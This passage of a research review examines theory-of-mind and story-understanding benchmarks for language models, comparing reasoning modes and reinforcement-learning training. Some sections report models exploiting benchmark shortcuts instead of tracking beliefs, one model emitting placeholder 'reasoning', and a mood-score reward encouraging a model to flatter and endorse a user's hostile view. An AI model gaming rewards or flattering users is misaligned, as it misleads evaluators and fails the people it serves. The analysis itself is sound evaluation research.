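| 1 | Where does Alexander think it is? | Suitcase |
| 2 | Where does Alexander think Lucas thinks it is? | Pantry |
| 3 | Where does Alexander think Lucas thinks Lily thinks it is? | Pantry |
| 4 | Where does Alexander think Lucas thinks Lily thinks Jacob thinks it is? | Bottle |

Alexander, Lucas and Lily were all present when Jacob left, and the pepper was then in the bottle, so the answer to the last question is the bottle. A quicker way to find the answer in a story like this one is to work out who in the chain left first and what that person last saw.

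In some stories the characters also make claims to one another. Every story comes with a note that people tend to lie and tend to believe anyone who left the room after they did. If Lucas later told Jacob that the pepper was in a red crate, Jacob would believe him, but Lucas's own belief would stay the same. Much of HiToM therefore involves tracking beliefs by applying stated rules, which is quite different from everyday social judgement.

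ToMATO (2025) is based on conversations between language models that play characters and put their thoughts into words. In one conversation, Liam presses his friend Ethan about what is troubling him, which turns out to be money. The model being tested has to choose how Liam feels then. The options include frustration that Ethan is not being open and anxiety about raising a sensitive subject. Both seem reasonable, so some of these questions are hard to mark fairly.

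ToMBench (2024) uses short everyday stories to test understanding of beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal speech. In one story, a manager who supports an employee looks through the employee's annual review and then nods to him as he walks past. The expected answer is that the manager wants to tell the employee he is getting a high evaluation.

### Nine models in matched pairs

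Gong and colleagues tested nine models. The table shows each pair's accuracy in per cent, without reasoning and then with it.

| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
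| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning version scored higher in every pairing on ToMBench and lower in every pairing on ToMATO. On HiToM, it scored higher in two pairings and lower in three. Only the Qwen3 rows compare a single model with its thinking mode on and off. The others compare related models that had different training, and none of the pairs compares a model before and after RLVR.

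The ToMBench gains were most consistent on questions about beliefs, where reasoning helped in all five pairings and raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.6% to 83.3%. On questions about desires, reasoning helped in three pairings and hurt in two. The widest gap on HiToM was on fourth-order questions, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8% and R1 scored 19.6%.

Gong and colleagues attribute the poor results to "slow thinking collapse", in which a model that reasons for too long drifts away from the right perspective and often abandons a correct first answer. Their main evidence comes from HiToM:

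- R1's wrong answers were mostly long, with a peak at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters.
- The accuracy of o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest setting for reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. On the other two benchmarks, the setting made almost no difference.
- Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.
- An intervention called Slow-to-Fast, which makes a model answer when it is about to write "wait" for the third time, raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 57.1% to 70.1%. It hardly changed Qwen3-32B, which went from 68.0% to 68.2%.

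They also suspected that the list of options was distracting the reasoning models. Without the options, R1's score on HiToM rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% in thinking mode but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% without thinking. With the options, the models often searched for reasons to pick one instead of working through the story in order.

A second intervention, Think-to-Match, hides the answer options until the model has finished thinking. It improved scores on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. Questions such as why a manager nodded have many sensible answers, so a model that has not seen the options may settle on one that is not listed.

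### Did the models run out of room?

Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. English text usually has four to five characters per token, so the limit is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the length at which R1's errors cluster. Many of these errors are probably responses that were cut off before R1 gave an answer. Gong and colleagues do not explain, in the main text or the appendices, how they scored such responses, but they are unlikely to have given credit for a missing answer.

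The same pattern appears in mathematics when the token limit is tight. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 2,048 tokens for each MATH-500 problem. It solved 68.4% with thinking mode off and 54.8% with it on. They also tested a 512-token limit on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. In thinking mode, only 37.4% of responses finished within the limit. Accuracy was 99.0% for those and 31.8% for the rest, even though the researchers tried to extract answers from the unfinished working.

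0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

Without thinking, the model scored 93.1%. A tight limit can therefore cause long responses to be mistaken for bad reasoning, even on problems suited to reasoning. Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation helps with formal problems and harms performance on social ones, but they did not test mathematics under the same limit.

If they marked unfinished responses as wrong, several of their findings are weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. Longer responses would be marked wrong more often simply because more of them hit the limit. Stopping Qwen3-8B at 1,500 tokens would help because the model would then always give an answer. That alone could explain the whole rise from 48.1% to 70.6% if about a third of its original responses had hit the limit and about 70% of the others were right. Slow-to-Fast could help for the same reason, since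 it also makes models answer sooner. Removing the options may have helped partly by shortening the reasoning, since a model with 15 locations to consider has more to write about.

The fall in o3's score is harder to interpret. OpenAI counts a model's hidden reasoning towards its output limit, so if the limit applied to o3, more effort would have led to more unfinished answers. Gong and colleagues do not make clear whether it applied.

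The ToMBench result still holds, because an output limit can only have lowered the reasoning models' scores. The deficit on ToMATO may also be real, since R1 gave fewer wrong responses there and their lengths varied more. But the gaps range from 0.5 to 5.7 points, and a small share of unfinished responses could produce them.

#### Contradictory answers in HiToM

You, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited HiToM in *Beyond Belief Nesting* and found that it has faults of its own. Each of its 600 questions appears twice, with different instructions, and for 138 of them the two copies have different "correct" answers. These conflicts affect no questions at orders zero and one, but 55 of the 120 at order four.

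Gong and colleagues' counts imply that they used both copies. A model that gave the same answer to both could then score at most 77% at the fourth order and 88.5% overall. At low effort, o3 scored 83.8% overall, which is close to the maximum.

The conflicts also complicate their finding that reasoning and non-reasoning modes have complementary strengths. Of the 240 fourth-order items, Qwen3-32B solved 58 in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. Unfinished responses might account for the 39 but not the 49. Contradictory official answers could account for some of both. If the two modes disagree about a duplicated question, each may match the official answer to one copy, so each appears to have solved an item the other missed.

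The audit also found that most of the deeper questions are simpler than they look. You and colleagues counted how many separate events a reader needs to settle each successive layer of belief. The fourth-order question about the pepper involves three events, the moves by Alexander, Lily and Sophia. Only three of HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions involve four. In 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the object's true location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. This may help explain why DeepSeek-V3's score barely changed between the second order (60.0%) and the fourth (60.8%).

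### Reworded tests

De Haan and colleagues gave short psychological tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. They ran Claude with thinking on and off, which is the study's only controlled comparison. Most of the established tests were too easy to separate the models. Only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on the Sally-Anne tests, which resemble the earlier question about Maya's keys. On the Imposing Memory test, which covers longer chains of mental states, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

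High scores on classic tests are weak evidence that a model can infer beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the stories and their answers are widely available online, so they are probably in the training data. For this reason, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on small changes that had earlier caused GPT-3 to fail. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it and then reads the label, "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why, which earned it half a mark.

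| Model | Marks out of 14 on the reworded tests |
|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 |
| Claude, thinking off | 7 |

The difference between the two Claude modes comes from six answers that received half marks without thinking and full marks with it. This supports the idea that thinking makes Claude more reliable, but the sample is very small.

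Thinking did not stop the models from applying a familiar pattern. In one story, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is out. The researchers' expected answer was that Adu would see the flower on the suitcase when he came back in, but every model scored zero. Claude's reasoning called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. However, the story states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and some people might give the same answer.

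De Haan and colleagues also reanalysed benchmark results that another team had published in 2025. On one of the benchmarks, FANToM, a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation, so the benchmark rewards consistency. On FANToM's strictest measure, GPT-4o scored 11.1%, while the reasoning models R1 and o1-preview scored 37.9% and 44.4%. But o3-mini never scored above 1.9%, so not all reasoning models have this advantage.

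Another benchmark, ParaphrasedToMi, shows how an average can hide the effect of reasoning effort.

| o3-mini's effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect at recognising mistaken beliefs but got much worse when the character's belief was correct. It may have begun to answer as if every belief were mistaken. Errors in the benchmark's official answers could also explain part of the decline. The benchmark is derived from an older one called ToMi, which You and colleagues checked with a program that works out answers from a record of who saw what. The program's answers differed from ToMi's on 32% of the questions that supposedly need no theory of mind. For the larger o1 model, more effort raised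 the average score from 67.8% to 73.0%.

The January and February results are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a model more reliably find answers it could already reach. De Haan and colleagues interpret their findings this way. Their stories are only a few sentences long and need little reasoning, so the models were unlikely to run out of space for it. The same is true of ToMBench, where Gong and colleagues also found that reasoning helped. The results conflict mostly on HiToM, whose harder questions lead to long reasoning.

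### Newer models on harder questions

HopToM, which You et al. built to replace HiToM, makes every layer of belief in a question depend on a different event. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and asked for written answers rather than multiple choice. When the models answered directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order and 21.9% on fifth-order questions.

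With thinking mode on, the average was 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. The two sets of averages may cover slightly different questions, but that could hardly explain a gap of around 40 points. This is strong evidence that writing out their reasoning helps current models with nested beliefs, though it does not show whether RLVR is the reason. The questions are hard for people too, as twenty participants, who could not reread the stories, got only 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right.

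The errors suggest why working through a question helps. You et al. examined two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, with thinking turned off. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question, as if the model had stopped partway along the chain. Hiding the paragraph that supported the shorter version sharply reduced the model's confidence in its wrong answer, while hiding the paragraph it should have used made almost no difference.

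The models then converted each story into a list of who saw what, and a program used the list to follow the chain of beliefs. With thinking on, this raised accuracy on fourth-order questions from 60.5% to 83.2%. On a subset of 90 questions, the program got every answer right when given correct lists, so the remaining errors on that subset came from mistakes in the models' lists.

The effect of answer options varied widely between models. These results are for direct answers to HopToM questions.

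| Model | No options | Seven options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% |

When models answer without reasoning, multiple-choice options can help a great deal, help a little or hurt. Gong and colleagues found that options hurt models that were reasoning, but these figures do not test that finding. Still, a multiple-choice score cannot replace a score on written answers, and changing the format could reverse the ranking of two models.

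### When longer thinking changes the interpretation

Long thinking can change what a model concludes about a speaker's beliefs, even when the model has ample room to finish. Kou and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, compared models with thinking on and off, allowing up to 8,192 tokens. Thinking made 30 of 40 open models less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" and "or" to mean "not both".

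They also interrupted Qwen3-8B at different points in its reasoning and made it answer. It inferred "not all" from "some" in 35.8% of cases with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% by the end. This resembles Gong and colleagues' description of later reasoning overriding an early answer, although the literal reading, in which "some" can include "all", is also legitimate.

Thinking improved the same model's accuracy on other tests of understanding, by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. Thinking does not make every model more literal, since it made DeepSeek-V4-Pro 8.9 points more likely to read "some" as "not all".

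### Using a belief to predict, judge and act

Most of these tests ask what someone believes. In ordinary life, people also use that knowledge to predict what someone will do or to judge whether they acted reasonably. *SimpleToM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests these three abilities separately. A story might describe a shopper who picks up a carton of milk without knowing that it has gone sour. The model has to decide whether she knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it, and whether paying would be reasonable.

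Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran this benchmark on small open models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time and correctly judged it 26.2% of the time. Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%. Scores this far below 50% mean the model was consistently choosing the wrong answer, perhaps because it answered as if the characters had the same information it had.

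Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%, so it could often use the information when prompted to. The study shows that a model can get nearly every question about beliefs right and still fail to apply the answers when predicting behaviour. It did not compare thinking modes, so it leaves open whether reasoning would close the gap.

*Sanzaru* (2026) compares thinking modes on a more practical task. Teams of models have to deal with a bomb when each member knows different things and communication is restricted. Qwen-3.8-Flash played the same 216 games under three conditions.

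| Thinking | Success | Ran out of time | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20.4% | 75 games | 97 games |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 41 games | 109 games |
| No limit | 59.7% | – | – |

With limited thinking, more teams acted in time, but they made slightly more wrong moves. Most of the improvement came only with unlimited thinking. In games where several actions had to stay correct as the bomb changed, the success rate rose from 8.3% with thinking off to 50.0% with no limit. The game also requires planning and clear communication, so better theory of mind may account for only part of the gain.

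## What happens when theory of mind is itself rewarded

Reasoning models may be uneven at inferring beliefs because their training rarely rewards it. If so, rewarding it directly should help. Several teams have tried this with small models, mostly using questions a program can mark. Scores rose sharply on the kinds of question in the training set, but gains on unfamiliar tests were much less consistent. Flaws in popular datasets probably explain some of the most impressive results.

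### Fourth-order questions without fourth-order training

Lu, Zhang and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in April 2025, in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions in the style of HiToM, none above third order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM, a dataset whose designers searched for plots that confuse language models. They used GRPO to reward correct answers in the right format. For comparison, they also ran SFT on the same questions with only the answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a 7B model built for long inputs.

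| Test | Before | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 40.7 | 84.5 | 86.5 |
| New fourth-order questions | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| ToMi (not in the training set) | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 91.1 | 90.8 | close to 0 |

GPT-4o scored only 46.2% on the fourth-order questions. GRPO barely changed the trained model's performance in mathematics, while SFT severely damaged it, probably because the model had learned to answer immediately instead of working through the problem. SFT still did as well as GRPO on questions about beliefs, without teaching the model to write any reasoning.

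The smaller models give more reason for doubt. The 0.5B model rose from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions. In a published example, its entire reasoning is "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, and it gives the same answer as the 7B model. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its HiToM score nearly doubled.

The 7B model did write out who saw what. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini this reasoning without its concluding sentence, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. This is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it seems, because in the published example the 7B model names the correct container well before its conclusion, so GPT-4o-mini could sometimes have copied the answer.

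### Large gains that did not carry over

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested more directly whether such gains carry over. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each of the seven possible combinations of HiToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, using 900 questions from each dataset. They held out three tests: HiToM's fourth-order questions, the OpenToM dataset, and a different type of FANToM question. OpenToM has longer stories about people moving objects, and its questions are about where a character thinks an object is or what the character would infer from its move. The held-out FANToM questions use the same kind of conversation as the training questions but require a list of everyone who knows a fact rather than a yes-or-no answer.

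| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 44.4 | 82.9 (trained on HiToM alone) |
| FANToM, yes or no | 27.0 | 91.5 (trained on FANToM alone) |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 85.1 (trained on ExploreToM alone) |
| OpenToM | 59.2 | 56.9 to 61.8 (all seven models) |
| FANToM, lists | 43.0 | 40.9 to 45.9 (all seven models) |

The model that scored 91.5% on FANToM's yes-or-no questions scored 40.9% on its list questions, slightly lower than before training. It had apparently learned to answer one type of question but not another type about the same conversation.

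Training also reversed the usual order of difficulty. A model trained on HiToM's first three orders scored 73.3% on first-order questions, 77.5% on second, 86.7% on third and 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data. A model trained only on fourth-order questions reached 85.8% on those, but its first-order score fell from 65.8% to 35.0%. A model that had learned to follow a chain of four beliefs should not have become so much worse at following one. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the models were exploiting patterns in the data.

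### What a shortcut looks like

One ExploreToM story takes place in a thrift shop. Brody puts a typewriter in a cardboard box, and then Evelyn comes in and moves it to a plastic storage bin. In which container will Evelyn look for it? A reader can get the right answer, the bin, by keeping track of what Evelyn knows, but also by just naming the last container in the story.

Suppose instead that Evelyn leaves and Brody then moves the typewriter to a drawer. Evelyn will still look in the bin, but the simple rule gives the drawer. If a dataset contains few stories like this, the rule earns almost as much reward as tracking beliefs. GRPO reinforces both, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

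Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, audited eight datasets for rules like this. They showed a language model sample questions with their answers and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They then turned each suggestion into a short program and ran it on other questions. A dataset failed if any rule scored at least 20 percentage points more than random guessing or always giving the most common answer. It also failed if superficial features, such as option length, were too closely associated with the right answer.

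HiToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi failed, while OpenToM, ToMATO and two datasets that include video passed.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | Give the object's location when one particular character in the chain left | 95% overall, 99% on third and fourth order |
| ExploreToM | If the question asks for a room and the story has only one, name it | 98% |
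| ExploreToM | If the question asks for a container, name the last one mentioned | 72% |
| FANToM | If asked whether someone knows a fact, answer yes when the extract includes that person's name | 85% |
| FANToM | Reject the option that contains "does not provide" | 100% |

The HiToM rule works best on the questions where the trained models did best, so a shortcut is the most likely explanation for the 94% scores in both 2025 experiments. Separately, You and colleagues found that most of HiToM's fourth-order questions have the same answer as a simpler question, which further supports this explanation.

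Some of the audit's rules are less damning. In ToMi, the answer to a question containing "really", such as "Where is the apple really?", is always the final container. But that question is about the apple, not anyone's beliefs, so the rule is a good way to answer it.

### Training on cleaner data

Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model Sarangi and Salam had used, on datasets that had passed. The table shows accuracy after training on OpenToM, averaged over three runs. In the second row, the training set contained only first-order questions.

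| Test | Before | After SFT | After GRPO with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM, second order only | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

GRPO without written reasoning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM, so the reasoning seems to matter. The researchers also changed crucial details in the stories, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answers changed. This lowered the OpenToM score of the model that reasoned by 7.9 points, compared with 17.1 for the SFT model.

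These results answer part of Sarangi and Salam's objection. Their models failed to generalise after training on three datasets that all had shortcuts, so the failure does not show that small models cannot learn a general theory of mind. The second-order result is also better evidence of learning than the fourth-order HiToM scores, because the audit found no shortcut in OpenToM. But the questions still come from the same dataset and have similar stories and wording.

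The evidence that the ability carries over to a different dataset is much weaker. The larger gain was on ExploreToM, but that dataset failed the audit, where three simple rules together scored 91%. The gain on ToMATO was 2.9 points. Sarangi and Salam's best model had gained 2.6 points on OpenToM, which they did not consider a meaningful improvement. Training on ToMATO itself raised the score by 22.5 points, about eight times as much as training on OpenToM did.

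Even the 2.9-point gain may not come entirely from training. In Sarangi and Salam's tests, asking the untrained model to reason step by step raised its OpenToM score from 55.3% to 59.2%. If Zhong and colleagues' untrained model answered ToMATO questions directly, the whole gain could come from the trained model writing out some reasoning first.

A convincing test would train one model on flawed data and another on clean data, then compare them on the same clean, unfamiliar dataset. Zhong and colleagues came close to this when they trained a model on ExploreToM and its score on HiToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. But HiToM has shortcuts of its own, so the fall may only mean that rules that work on ExploreToM do not work on HiToM.

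GRPO's advantage over SFT is also uncertain. Zhong and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher for GRPO than for SFT, which may have left the SFT models undertrained. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* compared the two methods on some of OpenToM's location questions and got mixed results.

| Model | SFT on answers | GRPO with free reasoning | GRPO with an if-then rule |
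|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.5 | 78.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.5 | 85.9 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.1 | 91.6 | 93.4 |

In the last column, the model had to write a short rule before its answer, for example that if Noor thinks there is oat milk in the jug, she will make the latte with it. This worked better than free reasoning at all three model sizes. The reward checked that the model had written a rule but not that the rule was true. The experiment also does not address transfer, because each model was tested on the same dataset it was trained on.

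### Harder questions and a reward for the reasoning

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that training can carry over to tests outside the training set. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 700 questions that experts wrote to defeat shortcuts. They rewarded the reasoning as well as correct answers. One language model judged whether the reasoning moved in order from noticing social cues to interpreting them, and another judged whether it fitted the story. A further reward term penalised repetition and excessive length. The table shows results on six outside tests.

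| Test | 4B before → after | 8B before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 74.5 → 75.1 | 77.3 → 77.5 |
| SimpleToM (knowledge, behaviour, judgement) | 54.1 → 92.9 | 61.8 → 96.8 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 53.1 → 68.0 | 59.2 → 70.1 |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 84.4 → 85.0 | 68.8 → 87.6 |
| HiToM | 56.2 → 65.8 | 55.0 → 70.8 |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 45.8 → 49.4 | 46.6 → 50.8 |

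Both models gained more than ten points on EmoBench, which is a real sign of transfer, but hardly changed on SocialIQA. The 8B model's rise on MotiveBench is suspect because training may mostly have fixed a problem with its thinking mode. The 8B model began far below the smaller model, but had scored 79.3% with thinking turned off.

The large gain on SimpleToM is also hard to interpret, because SimpleToM's stories, like many of the training questions, depend on something a character has failed to see. A model could therefore do well by assuming that characters are ignorant. o3-mini may have done this when greater reasoning effort made it worse at recognising correct beliefs. A test with equal numbers of ignorant and well-informed characters would show whether the gain comes from this assumption.

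When only its answers were rewarded, the 8B model gained an average of 12.2 points on these six tests, compared with 14.2 when its reasoning was also judged. The 4B model gained 6.6 points instead of 11.3, and its HiToM score fell to 52.8%. Judging the reasoning therefore seems to help the smaller model more, although it brings back the imperfect judges that automatic marking was meant to avoid.

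### Rewarding a simulated person's mood

Answering questions about people is only one part of social ability. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for making a simulated person feel better. In each conversation, a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, played a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. DeepSeek-V3 updated the person's mood score, from 0 to 100, after each of the first model's replies. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

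The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 such situations, using either PPO or GRPO, with and without written thinking. The best version used PPO with written thinking.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark (simulated user's final mood) | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 70.4 | 68.6 |

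General reasoning barely changed. All four trained versions scored slightly lower than the original on mathematics and slightly higher on programming. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose in the two versions without thinking and fell in the two with thinking. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, *MARO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training in simulated social settings improved both mathematics and instruction following, so the effect may depend on the kind of social training.

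The RLVER model's gain in empathy is harder to measure, because the same kind of simulated user, played by the same language model, supplied both the training reward and the test score. When Wang and colleagues made the simulated user more reserved and demanding, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. A model trained with the demanding user from the start scored only 44.7 with that user and 66.4 with the ordinary one, perhaps because it received too little positive feedback to learn from.

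The reward that Wang and colleagues call "verifiable" is a language model's estimate of how a person would feel. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that empathetic conversation cannot be verified in the usual sense, because no reply is uniquely correct and what a person needs may change from reassurance to practical advice. A mood score can also encourage flattery. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation in which the RLVER model endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict. The user's mood score fell to 10, compared with 45 for the untrained model. The example shows how agreeing with someone can differ from understanding them, though it is a single case from a paper promoting a rival method.

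### Rewarding the result of a negotiation

In negotiation, a program can calculate the reward without judging anyone's feelings. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model in six settings, including dividing goods, haggling over prices and arranging meetings. The reward depended on how good a deal the model got for the person it represented. When they trained the model separately for each setting, its average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619 out of 1, equal to GPT-5.1's.

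The skills carried over mainly between similar settings. Training on one price negotiation, based on Craigslist advertisements, raised the score on another from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on arranging meetings lowered the score on job negotiations from 0.479 to 0.311. Some of the skills the models learned were bargaining techniques. Before training, 3% of a buyer's opening offers were below its target price, and after training 78% were.

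Hua and colleagues also trained the model on examples that spelled out what the other side wanted and what it would do next. This improved results in every negotiation setting they tested, and by more than training on the moves alone. Better deals were associated with predicting the other side's next move, but not with inferring what it wanted.

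## Understanding stories: plot, cause and continuity

Thinking mode tends to help models slightly with questions about novels, but its effect on finding plot holes varies by model. No published study seems to have tested a model on long fiction before and after RLVR on mathematics. Rewarding a small model directly for detecting plot holes raised its score from 57% to 89%, although it may have learned to recognise edited text instead of contradictions.

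### What a story test can ask

The ferryman from the first section sells his boat in chapter two and has to borrow one in chapter nine. Questions about him could test several abilities.

| Ability | Question |
|---|---|
| Finding a fact | What did the ferryman sell in chapter two? |
| Tracking states over time | Does he own a boat when chapter nine begins? |
| Inferring causes and motives | Why did he sell it? |
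| Noticing a contradiction | If he rows his own boat in chapter nine, does the story still make sense? |

A model can answer a question about one detail of a story, such as what a ferryman sold, by finding a single sentence. Noticing a contradiction is much harder, especially if the question is only whether the story has a plot hole. A story of 50 sentences contains 1,225 pairs of sentences that might conflict, and something that happens in the story between the two may explain an apparent conflict.

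Existing tests cover these abilities unevenly. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) used literary theory to list fifty tasks involved in understanding narratives, then looked for benchmarks that test them. They found 78 candidates, but only 39 had data that anyone could obtain. They estimate that existing benchmarks cover about 27% of the tasks.

Four of the available benchmarks test the order of events, and four, including OpenToM and FANToM from the previous sections, test characters' motives. The survey found no test of what happens in a story or what causes it that met its requirements. The fifty tasks don't include noticing contradictions, so the survey files Flawed Fictions, the main test of that skill, under "plot". All but two of the benchmarks accept only one right answer, even though readers can reasonably disagree about causes and motives.

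Hamilton and colleagues also ran seven of the best-fitting benchmarks on three small models. GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, scored 100% on a test of emotions but 0% on TRAM, a multiple-choice test about time. The much smaller Llama-3 8B scored 59.5% on TRAM. GPT-OSS 20B's score of 0% is probably due to the form of its answers, as with the near-zero HaluEval scores described earlier.

### Which events move the plot

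*LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap in tests of events. It labels each event in chapters of literary fiction by whether the event advances the plot, adds detail or pauses the story. In the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for example, the plot advances when the White Rabbit runs past and pauses while Alice considers whether to make a daisy chain. The paper also links each event to the one it depends on.

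The models received the positions of the events and had to supply the labels and links. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of all correct answers that it found. A perfect score is 1.

| Model, thinking off → on | Labelling events | Linking events |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.30 → 0.24 | 0.05 → 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.46 |
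| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.51 → 0.16 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.46 → 0.15 |

The changes in linking are too large and inconsistent to be convincing evidence about understanding. GPT-4o, an older model without a thinking mode, scored 0.73, so GPT-5.1's score of 0.05 probably reflects trouble with the required format. The labelling scores are low partly because the task is open to interpretation. Agreement between human annotators was only 0.49 for labels, compared with 0.76 for links.

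### How Flawed Fictions creates a plot hole

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a model can notice a contradiction. Its plot holes are new, so a model cannot have memorised them from online discussions. The procedure would work as follows for the story of the ferryman.

1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts and lists facts from the first, such as the sale of the boat. It keeps only facts of moderate importance to the later acts, because changing a trivial fact would have no effect and changing a central one would make the story absurd.
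2. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story as if the fact were false. The ferryman now keeps his boat and uses it later.
3. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. The ferryman therefore sells his boat and later rows it across the river.
4. GPT-4o looks at the changed lines and judges five times whether they create a contradiction. The story survives if at least four of the judgements are yes.
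5. At least three people check the story, and it enters the benchmark only if most of them agree that the contradiction is real.

People accepted about 70% of roughly 300 edited stories. The benchmark combines 207 of these with 207 unedited ones, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends, with an average length of 731 words.

A model has to decide whether a story contains a plot hole, so guessing would score 50%. On a stricter measure, it gets credit for a flawed story only if it also identifies a sentence containing the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. For an unedited story, it only has to say there is no plot hole. Nine undergraduates studying English provided the human scores, which cover 50 of the stories.

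| Reader | Plot hole or not (%) | With location (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no plot hole" | 50 | 50 |
| Human readers | 76 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 66 | 55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 73 | 66 |
| o1, low effort | 71 | 65 |
| o1, high effort | 69 | 64 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 55 | 52 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63 | 47 |

In the cleanest comparison, thinking improved both of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no thinking mode, did slightly better with about a tenth as much output.

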